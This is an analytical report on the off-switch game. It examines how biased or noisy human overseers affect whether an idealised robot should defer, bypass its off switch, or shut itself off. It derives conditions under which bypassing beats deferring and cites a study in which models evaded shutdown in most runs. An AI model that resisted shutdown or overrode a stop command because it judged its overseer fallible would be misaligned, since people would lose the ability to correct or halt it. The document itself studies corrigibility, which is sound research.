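# Biased and noisy human overseers in AI shutdown decisions

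## The off-switch game and the ways an overseer can err

When an AI system acts on someone's behalf, that person usually wants to be able to stop it. Researchers call the task of building systems that allow this the shutdown problem. An off switch alone does not solve it, because a system with almost any goal will do worse at that goal once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A capable system could therefore have a reason to disable the switch, or to act before anyone can reach it, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

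One proposed solution is to make the person's preferences the machine's goal and leave the machine uncertain about what they are. A stop command is then evidence about those preferences, since the person giving it probably has information about them that the machine lacks. But people sometimes stop a machine they should have let run, or fail to stop one they should have. The more often they make these mistakes, the weaker the evidence from a stop command, and at some point a machine designed only to serve the person's interests would serve them better by ignoring it.

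### The game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a game between a robot and an overseer, the human who can switch it off. The robot is considering one action, whose true value to the overseer is U, on a scale where being switched off counts as 0. If U is negative, she would be better off with the robot switched off. The overseer knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

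The robot moves first. It can bypass her, which means acting without giving her the chance to stop it (disabling the switch is one way to do this). It can switch itself off. Or it can defer: propose the action, leave the switch working and wait. Only if the robot defers does the overseer get a move. She then either presses the switch or, by her silence, lets the action go ahead. The payoffs are:

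| Robot's move | If the overseer would press | If she would stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Bypass | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the payoff to both players, because the robot's only aim is to benefit the overseer. Their interests therefore never conflict, and the robot bypasses her only when it estimates that doing so is better for her.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example of Russell's to illustrate the payoffs. Rob, a robot assistant, must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average,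 8 more than booking without asking, because it avoids the bookings that would be bad for her.

### Why a perfect overseer is always worth asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the hotel result holds for any belief the robot might have, provided the overseer is perfectly rational, meaning that she presses exactly when U is negative. Deferring to such an overseer yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, and no other move does better in either case. If the robot gives some probability to each case, deferring is strictly the best move.

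Asking is still better when Rob is confident. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so that Rob is 90% sure she wants it. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. That advantage of only half a unit depends on Alice deciding correctly every time.

Neth then supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right. Asking is now worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%, so even an overseer who is right 98% of the time is not worth asking. In the first hotel example, where Rob had much more to learn, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and Rob does better by booking without asking only if Alice is wrong more than about 31% of the time. The error rate at which deference stops being worthwhile depends heavily on how sure the robot already is, and Neth points out that for any error rate above zero,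 there is a belief confident enough to make acting without asking the better choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an overseer can err. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The toddler should not be given an off switch. In the extreme case, the switch goes off for reasons unconnected with U, as if lightning had struck it. Deferring is then a lottery between U and 0, which can never beat picking whichever of the two looks better.

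### Noise and bias, false stops and missed stops

An overseer's errors can be biased, meaning they tend in one direction, or noisy, meaning they vary from one judgment to the next. An NBC New York article on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on judgment illustrated the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that reads two pounds too heavy every morning is biased, while one that reads two pounds over one day, a pound under the next and three pounds over the day after is noisy. Kahneman remarked that most cheap scales are both, and the same is probably true of most overseers.

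An overseer's noise is error that varies randomly around the right answer and becomes rarer as the stakes rise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model only this kind of error, in a human they call "noisily rational", and enough of it can by itself make it a mistake for the machine to defer. Neth's ε is cruder, since Alice is as likely to get a choice wrong when it is worth 90 to her as when it is worth 1. Bias is error in a predictable direction, which does not average out over many decisions. An overseer who dreads losses may press the off switch too readily, and one who is in awe of the machine may hardly press it at all.

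An overseer can err in only two ways, by pressing the off switch when U is positive (a false stop) or by not pressing it when U is negative (a missed stop). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives each error its own probability, so the model does not depend on why overseers err. Noise produces both kinds of error, while a strong bias produces mostly one.

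Comparing the number of false stops with the number of missed stops can give a misleading picture of an overseer's bias. In the example of the confident Rob, suppose Alice is wrong 2% of the time in either direction. False stops then occur in 1.8% of all cases and missed stops in 0.2%, a ratio of nine to one, even though Alice is unbiased. This happens because most of Rob's proposals are good, and only a good proposal can be falsely stopped. Real bias can also look just like an unusual set of values.

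### The press test and the silence test

What the robot should do about all this comes down to two questions, and both fall out of splitting the expected value of U according to what the overseer would answer. Write E[U | press] for the average value of the action in the cases where she would press, and E[U | silence] for its average in the cases where she would stay silent. Bypassing collects U in both sets of cases:

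value of bypassing = P(press) × E[U | press] + P(silence) × E[U | silence]

Deferring collects U only when she stays silent, since a press brings 0:

value of deferring = P(silence) × E[U | silence]

The silent cases appear in both lines and cancel, so the value of bypassing minus the value of deferring is P(press) × E[U | press]. As long as a press is possible, bypassing is therefore better than deferring exactly when the expected value of U given a press is positive. This report calls that condition the press test.

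Switching off is always worth 0, so the second line is enough to compare it with deferring. The AI does better by switching itself off than by deferring exactly when the expected value of U given silence is negative, a condition called the silence test.

A perfect overseer presses the switch exactly when U is negative, so E[U | press] is negative and E[U | silence] is at least zero. Neither alternative to deferring can therefore have higher expected utility than deferring, which proves the theorem about the perfect overseer.

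With a fallible overseer, the press test gives some odd-looking answers. When Alice errs 2% of the time and Rob is 90% sure of the hotel, a press from her is right about 84% of the time. Rob should think she is probably right but still want to book. A correct press saves 5 units on average while a mistaken one loses 45, so the average value of the hotel given a press is about +2.8. The test therefore depends on how much is at stake on each side as well as on how likely she is to be right.

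Reversing the first hotel's range of values, so that it is worth anywhere from −60 to 40, illustrates the silence test. Rob would now rather do nothing than book without asking. Asking a perfect Alice is worth 8, and asking an Alice who errs at rate ε is worth 8 − 26ε. At an error rate of 40%, the bookings she lets through are worth −5 on average, so her approval is not nearly enough to overcome Rob's doubts, and Rob should switch itself off.

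Only one of the tests matters at a time. If the action looks good on average beforehand, the robot's best alternative to deferring is to bypass, and the press test settles the matter. If it looks bad, the best alternative is to switch off, and the silence test does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express both at once with a quantity Δ, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two moves:

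Δ = the smaller of −P(press) × E[U | press] and P(silence) × E[U | silence]

The robot should defer when Δ is positive.

The two kinds of error enter the tests differently. Let f be the chance of a false stop when U is positive and m the chance of a missed stop when U is negative. Then

- bypassing beats deferring when P(U > 0) × f × (average gain) is greater than P(U < 0) × (1 − m) × (average loss);
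- switching off beats deferring when P(U < 0) × m × (average loss) is greater than P(U > 0) × (1 − f) × (average gain).

Wängberg and colleagues use these quantities, but their printed condition for bypassing the overseer has a wrong sign and a wrong probability, and could never hold as written. In the corrected version, an overseer who never makes a false stop (f = 0) gives the robot no reason to bypass her, no matter how many bad actions she allows. An overseer who never misses a stop gives it no reason to prefer switching itself off. If she makes both kinds of error, missed stops do strengthen the case for bypassing her, because they reduce the number of correct presses.

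### When the robot is already certain

A robot that is certain of U is the limiting case, and here the original paper needs a correction as well. Let π be the probability that the overseer lets the action go ahead at that value of U. If U is positive, the robot's best alternative is to bypass, and deferring changes the outcome by −U(1 − π), the loss from a possible false stop. If U is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, and deferring changes the outcome by Uπ, the loss from a possible missed stop. So:

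Δ = −U(1 − π) when U is positive or zero, and Δ = Uπ when U is negative.

Neither expression can rise above zero, and each reaches zero only if the overseer makes no mistake at that value of U (or if U is 0). A robot that already knows U can therefore only lose by deferring to an overseer who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this conclusion correctly, but they swap the two cases in their equation 4. Read literally, the equation would mean that a robot certain of U never loses by deferring, however erratic the overseer, which is the reverse of what they set out to prove. The swap remains in the version published at the IJCAI conference in 2017.

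Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also conclude that uncertainty about the overseer's utility is necessary for the robot not to disable its off-switch, though they reach this result differently. Their robot learns the overseer's utilities from a record of her choices, some of which she made at random because she could barely tell the options apart.

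### Deferring is more than listening

A well-known theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off on average, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their own result to it. Asking Alice can still be worse than not asking because, as Neth explains, a robot that defers has bound itself to her answer. If Rob could hear the answer and then do as it liked, hearing it would never hurt. At a 2% error rate, listening without obligation is worth exactly 40 to Rob and deferring is worth slightly less, because the listening Rob would book whatever Alice said. The press test checks whether the robot would want to overrule a press once it had heard one. If the robot stays free to do so, its overseer does not have an off switch, even though the robot may be well informed.

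The tests also apply to an overseer whose reasoning is flawless but who lacks some of the facts. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code it has is the old kind or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

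| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to press on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and to stay silent on version 2.0, where it is +2. This plan is worth 1 overall. But when the assistant holds the old code, a press would mean that she has version 1.0, where the old code is worth +3. The press test is therefore positive, so the assistant should run the old code without asking and ask only about the new code, which raises the overall value to 1.75. Under the always-ask plan, her presses on the old code are false stops, even though she reasons perfectly from what she knows.

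### An idealised robot

These results all concern a hypothetical robot that maximises the overseer's true utility and knows how often, and in which direction, she errs. It plays one round, can ask her without penalty, and can learn only from her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list that last restriction among the model's limits, since a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and only then decide. Neth observes that nothing in the transformer architecture used by current language models obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility.

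Experiments on real models do not bear directly on the tests either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the most thorough study available at the time, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The experimenters varied the wording of the instructions but not the reliability of the person giving them, on which the off-switch game depends.

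Part of the off-switch game's appeal was that designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, because a robot that had them wrong would still accept correction. Neth objects that once the overseer can err, even the ideal robot's deference depends on its prior belief about U, and designers know no more about how to get that prior right than they did about the preferences. This objection seems right. A robot with a badly mistaken prior can dismiss a sound stop command as a probable false stop, even though it has applied the press test correctly given its beliefs.

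## Random noise and a shifted threshold in one formula

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its overseer with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking a perfect overseer is worth 7, because she lets every good action through and stops every bad one.

Three overseers can each be wrong 30% of the time but make different errors. The first is wrong about 30% of the good actions and 30% of the bad ones. The second makes only false stops. The third makes only missed stops, and because only 30% of the actions are bad, she must miss all of them, so she never presses the switch.

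| Overseer | False stops (share of all decisions) | Missed stops (share of all decisions) | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 21% | 9% | 3.1 |
| False stops only | 30% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Missed stops only | 0% | 30% | 1.0 |

A false stop forfeits a gain of 10 and a missed stop allows a loss of 20, so a missed stop does twice as much damage. An overseer who never presses the shutdown button adds no value compared with having no overseer.

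This ranking depends on the payoffs, not on any merit in strictness itself. If the signs are reversed, so that the action is worth −10 with probability 0.7 and +20 with probability 0.3, acting is worth −1 on average and the robot's best alternative to asking is to switch itself off. An overseer who is wrong 30% of the time is then worth 3.0 if all her errors are missed stops and 0 if they are all false stops. The even-handed overseer is worth 2.1 more than the robot's best alternative in both versions. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that if an overseer is exactly as likely to allow an action worth x as to stop one worth −x, the advantage of deferring stays the same when every value in the robot's belief changes sign. If the overseer is biased, the advantage can change.

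### Five numbers that nearly settle the choice

Wängberg and colleagues argue that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability p that U is positive, the average gain g when it is, the average loss l when it is not, and the overseer's chances of being right about good actions (1 − f) and bad ones (1 − m). Their Theorem 9, which gives the value of each move, and Corollary 10, the condition for bypassing that they derive from it, each contain a misprint, so it is safer to derive both again.

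A robot that defers collects the gain when the action is good and the overseer allows it, and suffers the loss when the action is bad and she allows it. A press brings 0. Therefore:

value of deferring = p(1 − f)g − (1 − p)ml

value of bypassing = pg − (1 − p)l

bypassing minus deferring = pfg − (1 − p)(1 − m)l

Theorem 9 as printed has 1 − m where the first line has m, although its proof has the correct term. Under the printed formula, a perfect overseer in the opening example would be worth 7 − 6 = 1, no better than having no overseer.

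In the opening example, deferring is worth 7 − 7f − 6m, which is less than the value of bypassing when 7f + 6m is greater than 6. If the overseer makes only false stops, she can block up to six out of every seven good actions before deferring becomes worse than bypassing. At that point, 60% of all her decisions are wrong. If she makes both kinds of error at the same rate, the threshold is an error rate of about 46%. If she makes only missed stops, deferring is never worse than bypassing.

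A model that describes the overseer by a single accuracy figure represents these overseers identically. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two robots and gives the human one probability of choosing rationally. With that probability set to 70%, the model would describe all three overseers in the opening example and assign each a value of 3.1. That may be adequate for the paper's question, which was how two robots' decisions to seek supervision affect one another, but the model cannot represent an overseer whose only fault is being too strict.

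Wängberg and colleagues do keep the two error rates separate. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) criticise their method as unrealistic because it treats an overseer who errs as trying to minimise her own utility. This assumption seems to harm neither the method nor the result when she has only two possible answers, since the wrong answer also minimises her utility.

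The more serious problem is that the five numbers leave out which actions the overseer gets wrong. Suppose the good actions in the opening example are worth +2 half the time and +18 the other half, so the average gain is still 10. Two overseers stop all the bad actions, but the first also stops all the +2s and the second all the +18s. Both have f = 0.5 and m = 0, so the formula gives a value of 3.5 for each. In fact the first is worth 6.3 and the second 0.7. Since bypassing is worth 1, the robot should defer to the first and bypass the second. The five numbers determine the right choice only if the chance of an error is unrelated to the size of the gain or loss. The earlier conditions on f and m for bypassing and switching off depend on the same assumption.

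### Noise that fades as the stakes rise

The standard model of errors that become rarer as the stakes rise is Boltzmann noise, in which the overseer allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

Here β is the noise level. At β = 0 the overseer makes no mistakes, and as β grows her error rate rises toward 50%. At β = 2 she is wrong about 38% of the time when the action is worth 1 or −1, about 12% when it is worth 4 or −4, and less than 1% when it is worth 10 or −10.

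In the opening example, a Boltzmann overseer with β = 15 is wrong 30% of the time overall. Deferring to her is worth 3.4, slightly more than the 3.1 it would be worth if her errors were spread evenly, because she is less likely to be wrong about a loss of 20 than about a gain of 10.

To study how noise trades off against the robot's uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the robot's belief about U as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In their example of a toddler in a self-driving car, β is large, while μ is positive and σ is small because the car has little doubt that it should drive safely to preschool. They add that the argument is about the toddler's ability to reason about the car and would not apply to an adult passenger with a physical disability.

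Boltzmann noise doesn't fully describe a toddler's behavior. Under this model, she presses the switch only half the time even at the highest noise levels, but a toddler who can reach a big red button might well press it more often.

Agrawal and colleagues found the exact point at which Boltzmann noise makes deferring a mistake. A robot with a normal belief should defer as long as

β ≤ σ² / (2|μ|).

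When μ is positive, the robot's belief makes a good action worth x more likely than a bad one worth −x by a factor of e^(2μx/σ²). The overseer is more likely to press the off switch for the bad action than for the good one, by a factor of e^(x/β). If her factor is larger, her presses at stakes of size x prevent more harm than they cause. Both exponents are proportional to x, so the same factor is larger at every x, and the robot should defer when 1/β is greater than 2μ/σ². With μ = 1 and σ = 2, it should defer when β is below 2.

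### A theorem that covers more than noise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved their Theorem 2, which does not depend on the Boltzmann formula. It requires the belief about U to be normally distributed, but π(U), the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U, can be any smooth function.

Deferring is worth the average of U × π(U). For a normally distributed U, a standard identity splits that average in two:

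E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]

where π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value. Subtracting the value of the robot's best alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, gives the advantage of deferring:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

A correction is an answer that overrides the robot's best guess: a press when μ is positive, or silence when μ is negative. (A sentence in the published proof has the two signs of μ the wrong way round, but the theorem itself is right.)

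The first term is what the robot gains because the overseer's corrections depend on U. The second is what it would lose if they arrived at random. The gain is large when the robot is very uncertain about U (a large σ) and the overseer's answers track U closely (a steep slope). If her answers hardly vary with U, the slope is close to zero and the robot gains little by asking. If she is on average more likely to press the switch as the action gets better, the slope is negative and the robot should never defer to her.

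The theorem does not require the overseer to switch from pressing to staying silent around U = 0, so it applies equally to biased and noisy overseers.

### Adding the threshold shift

Suppose the overseer does not see U exactly. She forms an impression of it, which equals U plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and she allows the action if her impression is above a threshold b. If the error follows a normal distribution, she allows an action worth U with probability

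π(U) = Φ((U − b)/s).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and φ(x), used below, is the height of the standard bell curve at x. The noise level s determines how gradually she goes from pressing to not pressing, and the threshold shift b determines where that change happens. A positive b makes her too strict, and a negative b makes her too lenient.

The value of deferring to her follows from the identity behind Theorem 2 in three steps.

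1. From the robot's point of view, her impression has mean μ and standard deviation D = √(σ² + s²), because the robot's uncertainty about U and her own error add up. She therefore allows the action with overall probability Φ((μ − b)/D).
2. Raising every possible value of U by a small amount has the same effect on her answers as raising μ by that amount. The average slope is therefore the rate at which the probability in step 1 changes with μ, which is φ((μ − b)/D)/D.
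3. Putting both into the identity gives:

value of deferring = μ × Φ((μ − b)/D) + (σ²/D) × φ((μ − b)/D).

The formula also holds at s = 0, where the overseer has a sharp cutoff at b.

For a robot with μ = 1 and σ = 2, bypassing is worth 1 and deferring is worth the following:

| Threshold shift | No noise (s = 0) | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −4 (very lenient) | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| b = −2 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
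| b = 0 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| b = 2 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| b = 4 (very strict) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

With b = 0, noise alone makes deferring worse than bypassing once s exceeds about 3.3. This agrees with the Boltzmann limit of β = 2, since the two curves are almost the same at those settings. At U = 4, for example, the two overseers allow the action 88% and 89% of the time. An overseer at this limit is wrong in about 31% of her decisions.

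With s = 0, strictness alone makes deferring worse than bypassing once b exceeds about 2.04. An overseer with that threshold presses for every action worth less than 2.04. The average value of those actions to her is zero, so deferring and bypassing are equally good by the press test. About 39% of her decisions are wrong, and all of these errors are false stops.

Leniency has no such limit when there is no noise. An overseer with a sharp cutoff at b = −2 stops only actions worth less than −2, so she is right each time she presses the button. As b falls further, she stops fewer bad actions, and the value of deferring drops towards 1 but never below it. If the robot instead expects the action to be bad (μ = −1), strictness never makes switching off better than deferring, but leniency does once b is below about −2.04.

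### How noise and bias interact

The table also shows that noise and bias do not simply add up. When s = 2, an overseer with b = −2 is worth slightly more than one with b = 0. A noisy overseer who knows that most of the robot's proposals are good should give her own doubts less weight, and let an action through even if it looks slightly bad to her. The best threshold is the impression at which the expected value of U is exactly zero:

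best b = −μs²/σ².

For s = 2, the best b is −1, which makes deferring worth 1.20. At s = 3.3, where an overseer with b = 0 stops being worth asking, the best b is about −2.7 and deferring is worth 1.09. An overseer who uses the best threshold is always worth asking, however noisy she is, because her presses are then good evidence that the action is bad. In the off-switch game, noise makes an overseer not worth asking only because she takes her impressions at face value.

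The unbiased threshold, b = 0, is right for someone who sees U clearly, but for someone who does not, a moderate lean towards the robot's usual record can be good judgement. She would need to know μ and σ to choose the right amount of leniency, which also depends on the kind of proposal. Leniency may also not be enough, since deferring is worth only 0.97 at s = 4 and b = −0.5.

Noise makes a very strict overseer more useful. With b = 4 and no noise, she blocks every action worth less than 4, including most of the good ones. Random error makes her let some of the good ones through, which raises the value of deferring from 0.33 to 0.54. This is still well below the value of bypassing her, but the increase means that making a biased overseer more consistent can make her less useful.

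The robot tolerates more of both kinds of error when it is more uncertain, though not equally. If σ doubles from 2 to 4 while μ stays at 1, the limit for noise rises from 3.3 to about 12.9, and the limit for strictness rises from 2.04 to about 5.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers could make robots safer by making them more uncertain, using a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

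### The noise-only formula in the signalling game

Benavoli and colleagues derived the noise-only version of this formula differently. They treat the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The overseer's private information is her utility function, and her message is the record of past choices from which the robot learns about that function.

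In their version the alternative to the robot's proposal is the status quo, which has an uncertain value of its own. The overseer compares the two options with a separate random error on each, both with the same standard deviation, which I will write here as τ. Setting the value of the status quo to exactly 0 turns their result for deferring into

μ × Φ(μ/D) + (σ²/D) × φ(μ/D), with D = √(σ² + 2τ²).

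This is the formula above with b = 0 and s = √2 × τ. The factor of √2 appears because the overseer's comparison contains two errors. Benavoli and colleagues left it out of the choice rule printed in their first paper, although the formula for deferring there is correct, and restored it in their later one. For μ = 1 and σ = 2, the robot should stop deferring when τ passes about 2.3, rather than the 3.3 obtained without the factor.

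Both errors in their model have a mean of zero, so the overseer doesn't systematically favor either option. If the error on the status quo has a mean of b instead, she overrates the status quo by b on average. This bias produces the full formula with the threshold shift.

The noise in their model comes from forcing the overseer to choose between options she can barely tell apart. They also tried a version in which she can decline to choose whenever the difference in value is below a fixed limit. This version has no randomness, but a robot that is certain of her utilities still does worse by deferring to her when the difference is below the limit. In the later paper, they add that someone who cares about several things she cannot trade off against each other will also look noisy if forced to pick, since she may choose differently the next time.

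To test the theory, Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 overseers, each with a randomly generated utility function, and gave the robot 30 noisy choices from each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utilities never deferred. Three others that kept a probability distribution did defer, and they made similar decisions even though their approximations varied in quality. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give only point predictions, such as standard neural networks. The simulation supports this, but the result was almost guaranteed, because a robot that ignores its own uncertainty has no reason to defer to a fallible overseer.

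They also consider the case where asking itself reduces utility. A robot that is certain of the overseer's utilities will then never defer, even if she is perfectly rational. For an uncertain robot, the reduction is subtracted from the value of deferring. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, asking a perfect overseer is worthwhile only if the reduction is less than 0.40, and asking an unbiased one with s = 2 only if it is less than 0.17.

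### What averaging removes

If one overseer is too noisy, an obvious remedy is to ask several. Suppose 100 overseers each form an impression of the action, and the panel allows it if the average impression is above their shared threshold b. If their errors are independent, the average error has a standard deviation of s/√100, or s/10. Averaging doesn't change the threshold, because all 100 overseers have the same one.

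For the robot with μ = 1 and σ = 2, the effect depends on the overseers' bias:

| Shared threshold | One overseer (s = 4) | Average of 100 (s = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| b = 4 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Without bias, the panel is almost as good as a perfect overseer, and the robot should defer to it even though it should bypass any single member. With a strong shared bias, the panel is worse than a single member, because averaging removes the random errors that lead a single member to allow some good actions.

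Research on group judgement is consistent with this. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports that the average of several people's probability estimates is generally better than the individual estimates. But *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out that the average is exactly right only if the judgements scatter symmetrically around the truth.

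According to *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, large crowds benefit greatly from averaging when their members' errors are independent and very little when the errors are strongly correlated. Even a modest correlation limits this benefit. If the errors of any two panel members have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 100 members' judgments reduces the noise by a factor of only about 2.2, and adding more members could never raise that factor above about 2.24.

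Voting instead of averaging does not solve the problem. *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* explains that a majority vote on a yes-or-no question improves on individual judgement when people make different mistakes and are right more than half the time. Overseers with b = 4 and s = 4 are right less than half the time about any action worth between 0 and 4. Each would wrongly stop an action worth 2 about 69% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 such overseers would stop it almost every time.

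Averaging can reduce bias only to the extent that people's biases differ. If half the panel has a threshold of 4 and the other half −4, the average threshold is 0 and the panel of 100 is worth 1.38 again. Any bias that all members share stays in the average, however large the panel is.

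## Overseers who give too little weight to the future

A short-sighted, or myopic, overseer is too strict about actions whose benefits come late and too lenient about actions whose harms come late. A single threshold shift does not describe her, because it would make her equally strict about every action.

### Three models of short-sightedness

Suppose an action has the consequences r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, where the number counts the steps of delay before each one arrives. Economists usually assume that people discount exponentially, which means that each further step of delay multiplies a consequence by the same factor γ:

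value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, a benefit of 10 is worth 9.5 if it is one step away and about 6.0 if it is ten steps away.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated what a robot would infer from people with various biases, and they model myopia in two simple ways. The first is a γ that is too low. The second is a short planning horizon, where the person counts the first h steps and ignores everything after them:

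value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁

A third model, present bias, puts an extra penalty on everything that is not immediate. The penalty is a factor k between 0 and 1, and it is the same for tomorrow as for next year:

value = r₀ + k(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Economists write k as β, but β already stands for the noise level in the Boltzmann formula above. The bias disappears when k = 1.

Present bias makes people change their minds as a date approaches. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on 1 April most people would put the work off. An exponential discounter would never switch like this, because bringing both dates closer by the same amount doesn't change how she compares them.

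### The same habit produces both errors

Suppose one action has a payoff of -3 now and +10 after ten steps, and a second action has the same payoffs with the signs reversed. The right discount factor is 0.95.

| Overseer | Cost now, benefit later | Benefit now, harm later |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the true value | +3.0, silence | −3.0, press |
| Discounts at γ = 0.8 | −1.9, press | +1.9, silence |
| Counts only the first ten steps (now and steps 1 to 9) | −3.0, press | +3.0, silence |
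| Has present bias of k = 0.7 | +1.2, silence | −1.2, press |

The second and third overseers make a false stop on the first action and a missed stop on the second. The present-biased overseer gets both right, since her penalty does not grow with the delay. She wrongly stops an action only if its later benefits, properly discounted, are worth between 1 and 1.43 times its immediate loss. The overseer with γ = 0.8 would allow the first action if the benefit took five steps or fewer, but she wrongly stops it if the benefit takes 6 to 23 steps.

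The threshold shift b can describe all of this if it is allowed to vary between actions. Let N be the part of U that arrives now and L the part that arrives later, discounted at the right rate, so that U = N + L. An overseer who gives the later part only a fraction w of its proper weight lets the action go ahead when N + wL is positive, which is the same as requiring

U > (1 − w)L.

Her threshold shift is therefore b = (1 − w)L. For the overseer with γ = 0.8, w is (0.8/0.95)¹⁰, or about 0.18. This gives b = +4.9 for the first action and −4.9 for its mirror image. She makes no mistake if all the consequences happen at once, or if the early and late consequences are both good or both bad.

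If a robot proposed the two actions equally often, the overseer would make as many false stops as missed stops. These errors are completely predictable from when each action's costs and benefits arrive, but counted together without regard to timing, they would look like the errors of a noisy overseer with no bias.

### What the robot should do about each kind of action

Suppose the robot knows when each consequence will arrive but thinks the benefit after ten steps is equally likely to be 0 or 20. The overseer knows which it is. The action is worth −3 if the benefit is 0 and about +9 if it is 20, for an average of +3.0.

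The overseer with γ = 0.8 values a benefit of 20 at only 2.1, which is less than the cost of 3, so she presses in either case. Her press therefore leaves the robot's estimate at +3.0. By the press test, the robot should bypass her, since bypassing is worth 3.0 and deferring is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect overseer would have been worth 4.5.

With the signs reversed, the action brings a benefit of 3 now and a later harm of either 0 or 20, for an average net value of −3.0. The overseer stays silent in either case, so her silence doesn't change the robot's estimate, and by the silence test the robot should switch itself off.

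Her other two answers are much more reliable. She allows an action with a delayed benefit only if the benefit is above about 28, which makes the action worth at least 13.7. She presses over a delayed harm only if the harm is above about 28. The robot can therefore safely act on her silence in the first case and on her press in the second.

The advice to bypass her is the most dangerous part of this analysis. A robot that believes its overseer is short-sighted can dismiss almost any objection by predicting a large enough benefit far enough in the future, and she was supposed to check that prediction. In the example, the robot is right to proceed only because it gave the benefit of 20 a probability of 50%. At 20%, the action would be worth −0.6.

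It is also debatable whether a low γ is an error. Someone who always discounts at 0.8 never disagrees with her earlier or later self, so she may just care less about the future than the robot's designers do. The case for calling present bias an error is stronger, because the person would have chosen differently in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge such a person's welfare from a "long-run perspective", as if she were looking ahead from a time when nothing was immediate. They acknowledge that comparing welfare is difficult in principle when a person's preferences at different times conflict.

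### The shutdown that is always due tomorrow

In the off-switch game, pressing the switch takes the overseer no effort. Stopping a real system can take work, such as saving its data, warning the people who rely on it and arranging for someone else to do its job. This work comes immediately and most of the benefit comes later, and present-biased people procrastinate in such situations.

Suppose shutting the robot down takes 10 units of effort, and each further day of running does 2 units of harm, which the overseer feels the next day. If she waits a day, she bears 12 units in total, all of them tomorrow. With k = 0.7 and no other discounting, she counts those as 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, which is less than the 10 she would bear by shutting it down today, so she waits. Tomorrow she faces the same choice and waits again. After 30 days the robot has done 60 units of harm, six times the effort of stopping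 it.

She never approved of this. If someone had asked her the day before, when both options were still in the future, she would have compared 7 with 8.4 and chosen the earlier shutdown.

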